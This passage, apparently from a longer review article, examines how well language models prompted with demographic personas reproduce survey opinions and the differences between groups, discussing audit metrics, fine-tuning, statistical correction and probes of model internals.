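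The interviews and surveys helped much more than Peng and colleagues' 500 answers, probably because they were more relevant to the questions being predicted. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped closely with the interview. Even so, they estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The survey answers were mostly about other social attitudes. Peng and colleagues asked about topics less related to anything in their data. When Park and colleagues tested predictions of choices in games with real money, richer information did not help, and no version predicted the choices better than the sample average.

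Richer information also narrowed most of the gaps between groups. The next table shows the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups, in percentage points.

| Trait | Demographic traits only | Interview and survey answers | People's own answers two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

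The last column matters because some groups answer less consistently than others, and no model can predict an answer that the person would change two weeks later. Without a retest, an auditor could blame the model for the whole gap. Not every gap shrank, however. The gap for religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and using the interview alone widened the gap for race by 1.8 points.

These results are more useful for simulation than for auditing. A model given two hours of a widow's opinions can imitate her without any information about widows in general. An auditor who wants to know how a model portrays a group has to use short descriptions, and the evidence on those is much less favorable.

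An audit of underrepresentation should compare the distribution of a persona's answers with that of the group it represents, rather than count how many individuals the persona matches. Suppose 60 percent of the people who fit a description would answer "Yes". A persona that always answers "Yes" matches 60 percent of them. One that answers "Yes" 60 percent of the time reproduces the group's distribution but matches only 52 percent of individuals on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Rewarding a model for individual accuracy therefore encourages it to flatten differences within groups.

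### Climate opinions by race and gender

Some errors appear only when an auditor looks at combinations of traits. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3, the demographic profiles of 978 respondents to a national survey and had them answer 20 questions about climate change as each respondent. They placed all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the person's answer from the model's, so a positive gap means that the model overstated the person's concern about the climate.

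The simulated answers had 27.9 percent less variance than the real ones, or a standard deviation about 15 percent smaller. Models overestimated the concern of Black respondents relative to White ones by 0.030. They underestimated women's concern relative to men's by 0.021 overall, the only demographic error that all six models shared.

The gender gap varied by race. Among White and Hispanic respondents, women were more concerned than men, but among Black respondents, women were slightly less concerned. The models portrayed women as more concerned in all three groups, which understated the gap for White and Hispanic Americans and reversed it for Black Americans. An audit that checked race and gender separately would have missed the reversal.

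The sample is small for such a fine comparison. Judging by the number of answers, only about 100 of the 978 respondents were Black. The models overestimated Black women's concern relative to Black men's by 0.042, with a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 0.08. Among White respondents, they underestimated women's concern relative to men's by 0.030. The difference between these two errors, 0.072, is better supported, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.12. So the models' error about gender very probably depends on race, but a larger survey could find that Black women and men are equally concerned.

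Kim and colleagues also report that the models underestimated very conservative Black men by 0.19, the largest error for any group in the study. That figure must come from very few people, so it is best treated as a reason to survey more of this group.

### Why a model might portray a group badly

The gender error fits an argument by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Most online text does not state who wrote it, and when a text mentions a group, the writer may be an outsider describing its members. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore produce what sighted people imagine a blind person would say, which the researchers call misportrayal. Argyle and colleagues assume that giving a model a description brings out the views of people who fit it, but the description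 may instead bring out what others have written about them.

The two arguments make the same prediction where outsiders are well informed. Nearly everyone who writes about American politics knows how Republicans vote, so GPT-3 could have learned this from any of them. The predictions differ when a common generalization is false for a particular group. The generalization that women worry more than men about the climate holds for most Americans, but the models also applied it to Black Americans, for whom it is false.

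Wang and colleagues tested their argument with 3,200 human participants, 16 demographic identities and four models. They collected free-text answers from members of each group and, unlike in a survey comparison, from outsiders asked to answer as if they belonged to it. If a model's text resembles the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers, the model has reproduced an outside view of the group, and this happened for a number of the identities. The models' answers also varied less than the members' answers, which is flattening within a group.

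The researchers attribute flattening partly to training that rewards the most likely text. But a base model scores best in training when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so in principle it should learn the full range of a group's answers. Later tuning is a more convincing cause, since tuned models' answers varied too little in both OpinionQA and the comparison of base and tuned models.

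Their last objection would apply even if the simulation were accurate. Prompting a model with only an identity treats that identity as what determines a person's opinions. A researcher who wants varied answers on a topic unrelated to race or gender can get them by describing people in other ways.

Wang and colleagues accept that simulating respondents may be justified if taking part would harm real people, or if the simulation supplements human participants without replacing them. They reduced the problems, but didn't remove them, by using a name that suggests an identity instead of stating it and by raising the temperature to get more varied answers.

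### How the wording of a persona changes the result

If the wording of a persona matters this much, a poor result may reflect the prompt as well as the model. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of wording in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, using five models with public weights and 15 combinations of race and gender. They varied how the prompt assigned the role, for example by telling the model "you are" a certain person or by presenting the question as part of an interview with that person. They also varied how it conveyed the person's identity, by stating it or by giving a name that suggests it.

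The models portrayed marginalized groups less well than others, but the wording of the prompt made a considerable difference. Using an interview format and using names each reduced stereotyping and brought answers closer to those of real people. Larger models had no advantage. OLMo 2, with 7 billion parameters, did better than Llama 3.3, with 70 billion.

Names may help partly because they are a weaker signal of group membership. If the name has little effect on the model, its answer will be close to its default, with fewer stereotypes about the group but no more knowledge of it. To test whether names do more than this, an auditor can check whether the named persona's answers are closer to the group's real answers than the default answers are.

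The number of traits in a description also affects the models' answers. When Kim and colleagues gave the models only a respondent's gender, they overestimated women's climate concern relative to men's by 0.135. When the description also included race, the models underestimated it by 0.021. When the models were given only one trait, that trait apparently had far too much influence on their answers. An auditor who writes "answer as a woman" may therefore find a stereotype that a fuller description would weaken or even reverse, but users who type such short prompts will still get the stereotype.

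## Whether differences between groups survive in model answers

Auditors who use persona prompting usually score the model on each group separately, by how far its answers are from the group's real ones. But people often use surveys to compare groups, for example to learn whether Catholics and atheists disagree about pensions. A model can score well for every group and still get these comparisons wrong.

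### Three models with the same total

In *Population Fidelity* (2026), da Silva, Lukk and colleagues describe three groups of equal size, A, B and C, whose members place themselves on a scale from 0 to 10. The groups' average answers are 4, 5 and 6. Three imaginary models then answer for them:

- The erasing model gives every group the same answers, those of the whole population.
- The exaggerating model moves the groups' averages apart, to 3.34, 5 and 6.66, and makes each group more uniform.
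- The misassigning model gives group B's answers to group C and group C's answers to group B.

When an auditor pools the three groups, each model's answers match the population's exactly. The models are also about equally accurate for individual groups, averaging 0.93 on OpinionQA's scale.

To tell such models apart, da Silva and colleagues calculate three scores. Let *w* be the Wasserstein distance between two answer distributions, divided by its largest possible value, and let *s<sub>i</sub>* and *m<sub>i</sub>* be the survey's and the model's answers for group *i*. With *n* groups,

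accuracy = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *m<sub>i</sub>*)

The variation score compares how far apart the groups are in the model's answers and in the survey:

*A* = median *w*(*m<sub>i</sub>*, *m<sub>j</sub>*) / median *w*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s<sub>j</sub>*)

variation = min(*A*, 1/*A*)

Both medians cover all pairs of groups. A model scores 0.5 whether it halves or doubles the typical distance. The structure score measures whether the same pairs of groups are close together or far apart in the model's answers as in the survey. It is the rank correlation between the model's distances and the survey's, with negative correlations counted as zero.

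The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, (accuracy × variation × structure)<sup>1/3</sup>, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| | Average answers of A, B and C | Accuracy | Variation | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 4, 5, 6 | | | | |
| Erasing model | 5, 5, 5 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerating model | 3.34, 5, 6.66 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Misassigning model | 4, 6, 5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

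In the survey, A and C are 0.20 apart, and the other two pairs are 0.10 apart. The misassigning model produces the same three distances, but it puts A and B 0.20 apart instead of A and C. The median distance therefore matches the survey's, but the correlation between the model's distances and the survey's is −0.5.

The structure score has a serious weakness because it does not measure the direction of differences between groups. Suppose a fourth model swaps A and C, so that the group with the lowest average gets the highest. The distances between groups stay the same, so variation and structure are both 1. The model has reversed every difference, yet its accuracy falls only to 0.87 and its overall score is 0.95, well above the exaggerating model's. An auditor therefore also needs to check which group in each pair scores higher.

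### Answers that barely change between groups

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found that real models come closest to the erasing model. They compared several models' answers with those of World Values Survey respondents from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States on four questions about happiness, political position, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided the respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status.

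A model's answers to each question were strongly biased and varied little, and the bias changed between questions with no apparent pattern. For happiness, the median distance between two groups was 0.115 in the survey but 0.033 in the answers of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model.

A model whose answers vary little between groups can seem to favor one of them. Suppose 20, 50 and 80 percent of three groups answer "Yes" to a question, and a model answers "Yes" about 30 percent of the time for all of them. The model appears to represent the first group best. If it answers "Yes" about 70 percent of the time on the next question, where the groups are divided in the same way, it appears to represent the third group best. An auditor who asked only one of these questions could wrongly conclude that the model consistently favors that group.

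Boelaert and colleagues argue that critics are right to distrust simulated respondents but probably wrong to attribute the errors to social bias. Their four questions are too few to rule out social bias. Errors that look random on four questions can still slightly favor one group over hundreds, and audits with more questions have found such patterns, for example in favor of more educated people.

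Da Silva and colleagues, who reproduced the study from its original files, also report that a group's distance from the model's average answer explained as much as 95 percent of the variation in error between groups. This is weaker evidence than it seems. When a model gives every group nearly the same answer, that distance is almost equal to the error, so the result mostly restates that the model's answers vary little between groups.

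### Accuracy without structure

Da Silva and colleagues then applied their scores to the same questions and groups. They tested six newer open-weight models, each as released and after extra training on German or Mexican survey data. They also included GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, and two sets of answers from Mixtral. With four questions and up to two methods of eliciting answers, this gave 164 combinations, 96 of which used models with the extra training.

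Median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 combinations.

The erasing model, which gives every group the average answer of all the groups, scores between 0.85 and 0.92 on accuracy, depending on the question. Only seven combinations scored higher.

Models that varied their answers more did not usually match the real pattern of differences between groups. Of the 52 combinations that used newer models in their released form, 43 understated the typical difference between groups and nine overstated it. Only one of those nine had a structure score above 0.1.

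Noise in the survey probably accounts for part of the low structure, because the groups have only about 40 respondents on average. If two groups of 40 are drawn from populations that are both evenly split on a yes-or-no question, their results will differ by about 9 percentage points on average by chance. A new survey of the same populations would therefore not reproduce all the distances either. The researchers do not report the score that such a survey would get, which is the fair ceiling for a model.

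Noise can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.73 overall for religious attendance, which is possible only with a structure score of at least 0.46. It scored between 0.27 and 0.42 overall on the other three questions.

### The reassigned-profile test

When a model's answers differ between groups, the model may have inferred the difference from what individual people think, or only from the group labels in the prompt. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes these two cases.

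They used 1,000 respondents and 63 questions from Pew's 2019 poll on economic inequality, which is part of OpinionQA. They also used 1,513 American respondents and 27 questions from a 2023 survey on national identity by the International Social Survey Programme. Eleven open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, predicted how each person would answer each question. The test works as follows:

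1. Every prompt includes eight of the person's real answers to other questions.
2. In one version, the prompt also includes the person's own profile, which has 15 entries such as age, income, race and religion. In another version it includes the profile of a randomly chosen stranger, and in a third it includes no profile.
3. The researchers average the option probabilities over the members of each group and compare the groups.
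4. They sort the answers given with strangers' profiles in two ways, by the group the real person belongs to and by the group named in the prompt.

A difference between two groups counted as real if it was at least 5 percentage points in the survey and statistically significant. The Pew panel had 1,281 such differences. A model counted as reproducing one if its answers showed a difference in the same direction that met the same standard.

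| Profile in the prompt | How the researchers sorted the answers | Real differences reproduced, Pew panel, median model |
|---|---|---|
| None | By the real person's group | 23% |
| The person's own | By the real person's group | 42% |
| A stranger's | By the real person's group | 12% |
| A stranger's | By the group named in the prompt | 36% |

Most of the differences therefore followed the label. In the national identity survey, models given strangers' profiles reproduced 25 percent of the differences by label and 12 percent by person. As a check, the researchers took answers that models gave without seeing any profile and sorted them by the strangers' profiles, which reproduced only about 1 percent of the differences.

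For example, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than people earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside retirement accounts. When the median model was given a stranger's profile for each person, the gap in its answers was 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt, but only 2 points when grouped by the person's actual income.

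Including the eight earlier answers made little difference to how well the models reproduced differences between groups. With the profile alone, seven of the models reproduced 40 percent of the Pew differences, compared with 42 percent when they also had the eight answers. When the researchers removed five of the profile's 15 entries, including religion, the share of religious differences that the median model reproduced fell from 23 to 13 percent.

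For estimates of the whole sample, it mattered much less whose profile the open-weight models received. A stranger's profile improved these estimates about as much as the person's own. An auditor who compares only these estimates would therefore probably not notice if the profiles belonged to the wrong people.

### What a statistical model could recover

To find out how well the information in the prompts could predict group differences, Wang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each question, which they call the reference model. It learned from other respondents' answers to that question, then predicted a person's response from the same eight answers and profile. With people's own profiles, it reproduced 82 percent of the Pew differences. With strangers' profiles, it reproduced 27 percent when the researchers sorted the answers by real person, compared with 12 percent for the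 language models.

The reference model's predictions also followed the label, so following it is not an error in itself. Anyone told that a person earns $100,000 could sensibly use this to guess whether they own stocks. The reference model had an advantage because it learned from real answers to the question it was predicting. A researcher who wants to simulate a new question has no such answers. But the reference model's results show that the eight answers contained information about group differences that the language models did not use.

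This weakens a common check on synthetic panels, which is whether they reproduce known differences between groups. A model can reproduce many of these differences from labels alone, without capturing the views of the particular people it stands in for. But an auditor who wants to know how a model portrays Catholics or retirees needs to measure the effect of the label. Sorting the answers by strangers' profiles isolates that effect, because the random assignment breaks the link between the label and the person's other answers.

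### Circumstances and attitudes

Even with the right profile, the models understated the differences between groups. The median model's typical difference was 0.21 times the real one in both surveys. The reference model's was 0.74 times the real one in the Pew panel and 0.55 times in the other survey.

The ratio varied widely between models, so the median of 0.21 is a poor guide to the strongest ones. In the Pew panel, the ratio was below 0.05 for three models with 7 billion parameters, but 0.64 for Qwen3.5 27B and 0.85 for Gemma 4 31B. GPT-6.1 Terra, which the researchers tested separately, also had a ratio of 0.64. Even the best models reproduced only about 60 percent of the Pew differences.

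The results depended greatly on the type of question. The researchers divided the Pew questions into those about people's own circumstances, such as debts and savings, and those about attitudes, such as views on what the government should provide.

| Type of question | Real differences | Reproduced by the median model | Reproduced by the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 474 | 76% | 92% |
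| Attitudes | 807 | 22% | 77% |

The size of the differences does not explain this gap. Among differences of at least 20 points, the median model reproduced 92 percent of those in circumstances but only 34 percent of those in attitudes. The reference model reproduced 99 percent of those in circumstances and 94 percent of those in attitudes.

Wang and colleagues suggest that circumstances follow closely from income, age and education, while attitudes vary widely within every group. That would make attitudes harder for any method to predict, but they were only moderately harder to predict with the reference model, so the language models had probably also learned less about how groups differ in their attitudes. The researchers describe the split between circumstances and attitudes as exploratory, and the idea came from their earlier comparisons by race, so it should be tested on another survey.

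The models reproduced differences by religion and ethnic origin especially poorly. In the Pew panel, the median model's typical difference between religious groups was 0.63 times the real one on questions about circumstances, but zero on questions about attitudes. In the national identity survey, whose questions are mainly about attitudes, the median model's typical difference between ethnic origins was 0.01 times the real one. The reference model's ratios for religion and ethnic origin were between 0.45 and 0.67.

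Across all traits, about one in nine of the clear differences between groups in the models' answers were the reverse of the real ones. The share was about a quarter for religion in the Pew panel and almost half for ethnic origin in the other survey.

Roman Catholic respondents were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models showed atheists as more likely to say so. In the national identity survey, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, but six models showed the opposite. The reference model reversed none of the differences between these two groups.

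### Why Pew found exaggerated differences

In 2026, Pew tested digital twins and found that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because Pew took one answer from each twin, while their own study averaged the probabilities of all the options. They did not test this explanation.

Taking one answer need not enlarge a difference. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another really answer "Yes", a gap of 20 points. A model gives "Yes" a probability of 55 percent for every member of the first group and 45 percent for every member of the second. The simulated gap then depends on how the researcher obtains the answers:

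| Method | Simulated gap |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 10 points |
| Draw one answer per person at temperature 1 | 10 points on average |
| Draw one answer per person at temperature 0.7 | 14 points on average |
| Take the likeliest answer for each person | 100 points |

Drawing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities adds noise but doesn't change the expected gap. The gap grows when the method favors the most likely answer, as it does at a low temperature. The suggestion can therefore explain Pew's result only to the extent that the procedure favored likely answers.

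Da Silva and colleagues used both option probabilities and single answers drawn at temperature 0.7, so their results allow a rough test. Among the newer models in their released form, differences between groups were too large in 3 of 24 combinations with option probabilities and in 6 of 28 with sampled answers. Only the second count includes GPT-5.6 Terra.

A cleaner comparison is within one model, Qwen3-VL 2B, where sampling increased the variation between groups on all four questions. The ratio of simulated to real variation rose from 0.70 to 0.91 for happiness and from 0.81 to 1.04 for trust. The elicitation method can therefore change whether a model slightly understates or slightly exaggerates group differences. But every model understated the differences in happiness and political position when it gave one answer per respondent, so this method alone does not reliably produce exaggeration.

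The studies also compared different groups. Pew compared people by party, among other traits, while the profiles in Wang and colleagues' study included neither party nor ideology. Models may well exaggerate political differences while understating religious ones. Park and colleagues' simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 offer some support for this, since the simulated attitudes followed ideology much too closely.

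The way Wang and colleagues selected gaps also makes exaggeration harder to find. They examined only gaps that the survey had established, so their ratio leaves out any gap that appears only in a model's answers. Selecting gaps that were large in a sample tends to overstate their true size, especially when some groups have as few as 30 respondents, and this lowers the ratio.

An auditor could tell these explanations apart by giving one model the same prompts and calculating each gap from the answer probabilities, from sampled answers and from the most likely answers. The auditor should report results for party separately from those for other traits, and include pairs of groups that do not actually differ.

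### Training on survey answers

If a model's answers don't reflect how groups differ in their attitudes, developers could try to correct this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Several teams have done this, and the results seem to depend on whether the examples contain those differences.

Da Silva and colleagues used an existing method called CultureLLM for their German and Mexican versions. They trained each model on 50 World Values Survey questions and many paraphrases of them, with one target answer per question for the whole country. The training questions did not include any of the four test questions.

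The Mexican training brought the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average, raising that score by 0.038, but the overall score for groups within Mexico fell by 0.010 on average. The German training moved the models' average answers further from the German average, lowering that score by 0.084. Both kinds of training made the models' answers for different groups within the target country more alike. The median variation score fell from 0.75 to 0.50 for Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 for Mexico, as one would expect when a model learns a single answer for everyone in a country.

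Other methods train a model on full answer distributions. SubPOP, which Suh and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the most direct attempt to teach group differences. Its training data contain 71,026 distributions showing how 22 groups of Americans answered 3,229 questions from Pew's panel. Da Silva and colleagues compared it with other kinds of training on Qwen3-VL 2B. The table gives medians over four questions and two elicitation methods.

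| What the model learned from | Match with the average answer | Structure | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.842 | 0.055 | 0.259 |
| One German answer per question | 0.827 | 0.024 | 0.164 |
| One Mexican answer per question | 0.841 | 0.027 | 0.093 |
| Answer distributions of 46 countries | 0.883 | 0.082 | 0.330 |
| Answer distributions of American groups (SubPOP) | 0.843 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

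The country distributions helped most, but their training data included two of the four test questions for four of the five countries. SubPOP lowered the overall score in six of eight tests. It raised the score only for religious attendance, which eight of its training questions covered.

This was a hard test for SubPOP because it was trained on data from Americans and then had to reproduce differences among much narrower groups in five countries. The experiment shows that such training does not automatically carry over to other populations, but it does not show how well SubPOP works for the American groups in its data. It used only one small model, so it also provides little evidence about larger ones.

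In January 2026, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT, a set of small models, each trained on Reddit posts by one group, such as Germans or conservatives. Both methods simulated ten groups' answers to 193 World Values Survey questions. OpinionGPT's answer distributions were closer to the real ones for eight of the ten groups, but it overstated disagreement within many groups, while persona prompting understated it.

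The study then tested whether the simulated groups reproduced the correlations between questions. If real groups that value religion more also tend to value obedience more, the simulated groups should show the same pattern. The researchers calculated every such correlation from the ten groups' average answers, then scored how well the simulated correlations matched the real ones, with 1 being a perfect match. Persona prompting scored 0.16 and OpinionGPT 0.09, while two random halves of the real survey scored 0.999 against each other. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, persona prompting scored 0.24 and OpinionGPT −0.02.

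OpinionGPT may do worse because it trains a separate add-on for each group, so nothing keeps the groups' positions consistent with one another. Both scores are so low that it matters little which method scored higher. The result also comes from one small base model and Reddit posts, so it is only indirect evidence about training on survey answers.

Fine-tuning can also change which group a model represents worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked three models how important God is in the lives of people with 63 profiles from China, Slovakia and the United States. They then trained Bielik, a Polish model, on answers that people who fit its five worst-represented profiles had given to other questions. Its error fell by 16.8 percent, and it improved for all five profiles.

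Before fine-tuning, the worst-represented profiles were of older Americans, and afterward they were all of older Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that fine-tuning redistributed the bias instead of removing it. A change in which profiles rank worst is not enough to show this, because some profiles must always rank last, even if every score improves. An auditor should therefore report each group's score before and after training. The study also tested only one question, on which the Chinese and American populations differ greatly.

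### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Researchers can also correct a model's estimates with human answers, without changing the model. Wang and colleagues cite Krsteski and colleagues (2026), who found that combining model predictions with a small set of human answers can restore valid population estimates. They suggest that such corrections might also help with group comparisons that no model gets right.

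A simple correction estimates the model's average error from people who have answered the question, then removes it:

corrected estimate = model's average for everyone + average of (human answer − model's answer) among the people surveyed

Suppose a model estimates that 70 percent of a group support a policy. A researcher surveys 200 randomly chosen members and finds that 50 percent support it, while the model's answers for the same 200 people average 68 percent. The model's estimate for these people is 18 points too high, so the researcher subtracts 18 from 70 to get a corrected estimate of 52 percent for the whole group.

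To correct a comparison between groups, the researcher must estimate the error separately for each group. If a model's estimate is 17 points too low for Catholics and 17 points too high for atheists, and the sample contains equal numbers of both, the average error is zero. Applying a single correction to everyone would leave the error in the comparison unchanged.

The correction removes bias, but it may add little precision. If *r* is the correlation between people's real answers and the model's answers for them, and the researcher gives the model's answers the best possible weight, *n* human answers are worth at most about

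*n* / (1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>)

human answers without a model. In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies of digital twins, the average correlation was 0.20. At that level, 500 human answers are worth about 520. A correlation of 0.7 would make them worth about 980.

In practice, small groups benefit least because the researcher must still find and survey enough of their members. With 100 real members and a correlation of 0.20, the margin of error for an evenly split group falls only from 9.8 points to 9.6.

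## What models encode about groups and what they answer

A language model may misstate a group's views because it contains little information about what the group's members think. Or the information may be in the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt, but have little effect on its answer. The answers alone are not enough to tell which. If the information is missing, the developer needs better data about the group, but if it is present, a better way to extract it may be enough.

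### Two distributions from one model

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the percentages a model states match human answers more closely than the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) examined whether the two methods give the same most likely answer. Their 2025 comparison of models with 66 countries and regions used only stated percentages.

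In one study, researchers told three open-weight models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each country. They collected both the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options and the percentages the models stated. On average, the two methods gave different top options for 37 percent of the questions.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
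|---|---|---|---|
| Score, option probabilities | 0.765 | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Score, stated percentages | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.843 |
| Closeness of top option, option probabilities | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.748 |
| Closeness of top option, stated percentages | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.765 |

The scores use OpinionQA's scale. Closeness is 1 if the top option is also the country's most common answer, and falls to 0 if the two are at opposite ends of the range of answers.

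Liu and colleagues call the stated percentages the model's knowledge and the option probabilities its behavior. The last two rows are a reason to doubt the "knowledge" label. The stated percentages were hardly better than the option probabilities at identifying a country's most common answer, and they scored higher mainly because they were more spread out. On a measure of spread that runs from 0 (every answer on one option) to 1 (an even split), people's answers averaged 0.77. When the prompt named no country, the stated percentages averaged 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the model, and the option probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. The stated percentages are also behavior, since a user who asks what share of Mongolians trust their neighbors will get a stated percentage.

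Spread-out answers can produce odd rankings. With no country named, OLMo's stated percentages matched the United States best of the 66 countries and regions, with a score of 0.892, and Mongolia second best, with 0.888. Splitting the percentages evenly would score 0.800 for the United States and 0.863 for Mongolia, so the model beat an even split by 0.092 for the United States but by only 0.025 for Mongolia.

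The researchers' remedy is to mix the two distributions:

mixed share = *w* × option probability + (1 − *w*) × stated percentage

They choose the weight *w* to keep the mixture close to the stated percentages, with a penalty whenever the mixture and the option probabilities have different top options. Suppose a model states 40, 35, 15 and 10 percent for four options, but its option probabilities are 21, 65, 10 and 4 percent. With a weight of 0.4 on the option probabilities, the mixture is about 32, 47, 13 and 8 percent, and the second option is on top, as it is in the option probabilities.

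In tests on six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the mixture had the same top option as the option probabilities 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the stated percentages. But the mixture was further from human opinion. To match people's answers, 33.8 percent of its answers would have to move to another option, compared with 28.8 percent for the stated percentages.

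Liu and colleagues also tested whether models answered questions about everyday culture more accurately for countries with higher scores. Over 11 countries, the correlation between score and accuracy averaged 0.66 for both the mixture and the option probabilities, and 0.62 for the stated percentages. Mixing had no advantage over the option probabilities alone on this test. An auditor can avoid choosing a mixing weight by reporting both original distributions.

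### How probes and patches work

Researchers need access to a model's internals to look for information that doesn't appear in its answers. A model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers.

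A linear probe uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict something, such as the share of a group that would answer "Yes". The researcher fits the weights on some examples and tests them on others, without changing the model. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information related to the answer, but the model may not use that information.

The probe may also have learned the answer from its own training examples. One control is to retrain it with shuffled labels. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) used this control on probes that identified which party a political statement came from. On new statements, the probes trained on the correct labels scored above 0.96 out of 1, while those trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.33.

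Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, perhaps about a young Democrat, and saves some of the activations. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, about an older Republican, and replaces the activations in the same place with the saved ones. If the answer moves toward the one the model gave for the young Democrat, the activations in that place influence the answer.

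### Opinions that probes can read

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026), in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, used probes to predict the answers of 22 demographic groups. The predictions matched human answer distributions 50 to 59 percent better than the models' own outputs did. The method was competitive with fine-tuning and used 278 times less computation.

The information appeared rapidly in the middle layers. The researchers traced the gap between the probes and the outputs to the unembedding, the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for each token. If they are right, much of the information survives until that step and is lost there. They also found features in the attention heads that respond to particular groups, and altering such features changed the models' outputs. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*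 (2025) had already described steering responses to the political left or right through attention heads.

A probe fitted to survey answers can learn about public opinion from the survey itself rather than from the model. Ball and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting their probes to parties' positions, mostly from voting-advice websites. They used the probes to find components that raise or lower the probability of a party's name, then measured how strongly descriptions of voters activated those components. They tested seven models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on elections in six countries.

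Estimates from the activations were often closer to election surveys than estimates from the output probabilities were. This advantage was most consistent for demographic traits in the United States and the United Kingdom, and weaker for political orientation in the Netherlands and views on immigration in Germany. It was usually larger in tuned models than in their base versions.

Ball and colleagues recommend using the activations when the output probabilities are spread over many categories. But the regression behind this rule focused on cases where the activations had already done better, so the rule needs testing on all cases.

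### A map of groups inside Mistral 7B

A probe can predict each group's answers fairly well without showing whether the model places similar groups close together. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested this on the base version of Mistral 7B, using 169 groups defined by two traits each, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The groups' real answers came from 15 Pew polls.

For every pair of groups defined by the same two kinds of trait, Robbani calculated the average Wasserstein distance between the groups' real answers. Robbani also calculated the distance between the model's activations for prompts that described each group and asked no question. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances measures how closely the differences between groups inside the model match the differences in their real answers. Da Silva and colleagues' structure score is a similar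 comparison that uses a model's answers instead of its activations.

Robbani examined 1,089 places in the model, including all 1,024 attention heads. The best of that many heads can score well by chance, so Robbani chose heads using some of the prompt wordings or groups and scored them on the rest. The second column below gives these scores. The other two columns are for a single head, number 16 in layer 11, which had stood out for several kinds of group.

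| Traits that define the groups | Best head, corrected for selection | Head 16, group description only | After adding a survey question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

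Some of the match comes from the wording, because similar groups often have similar labels. After Robbani controlled for word similarity, head 16's correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35. For race and religion, it fell to 0.23, a correlation that could be due to chance. The map for race and religion also depended heavily on how the groups were described. At its best head, the correlation was 0.16 with one description format and 0.45 with another.

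### From the map to the answer

Robbani then measured how much closer the model's option probabilities came to a group's real answers when the prompt described that group instead of another. The average improvement was about 0.004 on a total error of about 0.37, so swapping the whole identity removed less than 2 percent of the error. In one example, two age groups differed by 11 points in the survey, but swapping the identities moved the model's answer by only 1.7 points. The 2 percent figure measures improvement, so it would also be small if the answers moved a lot but often in the wrong direction.

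In the patching experiment, Robbani tested each layer by replacing the outputs of all 32 of its heads at the tokens that stated the group's identity. The experiment used 12 pairs of groups for each combination of traits. At layer 11, only the effect for race and ideology remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was 42 percent as large as the effect of replacing the whole identity in the prompt. Yet the map for race and ideology was one of the weakest. Education and income had one of the best maps but showed no clear effect at any layer.

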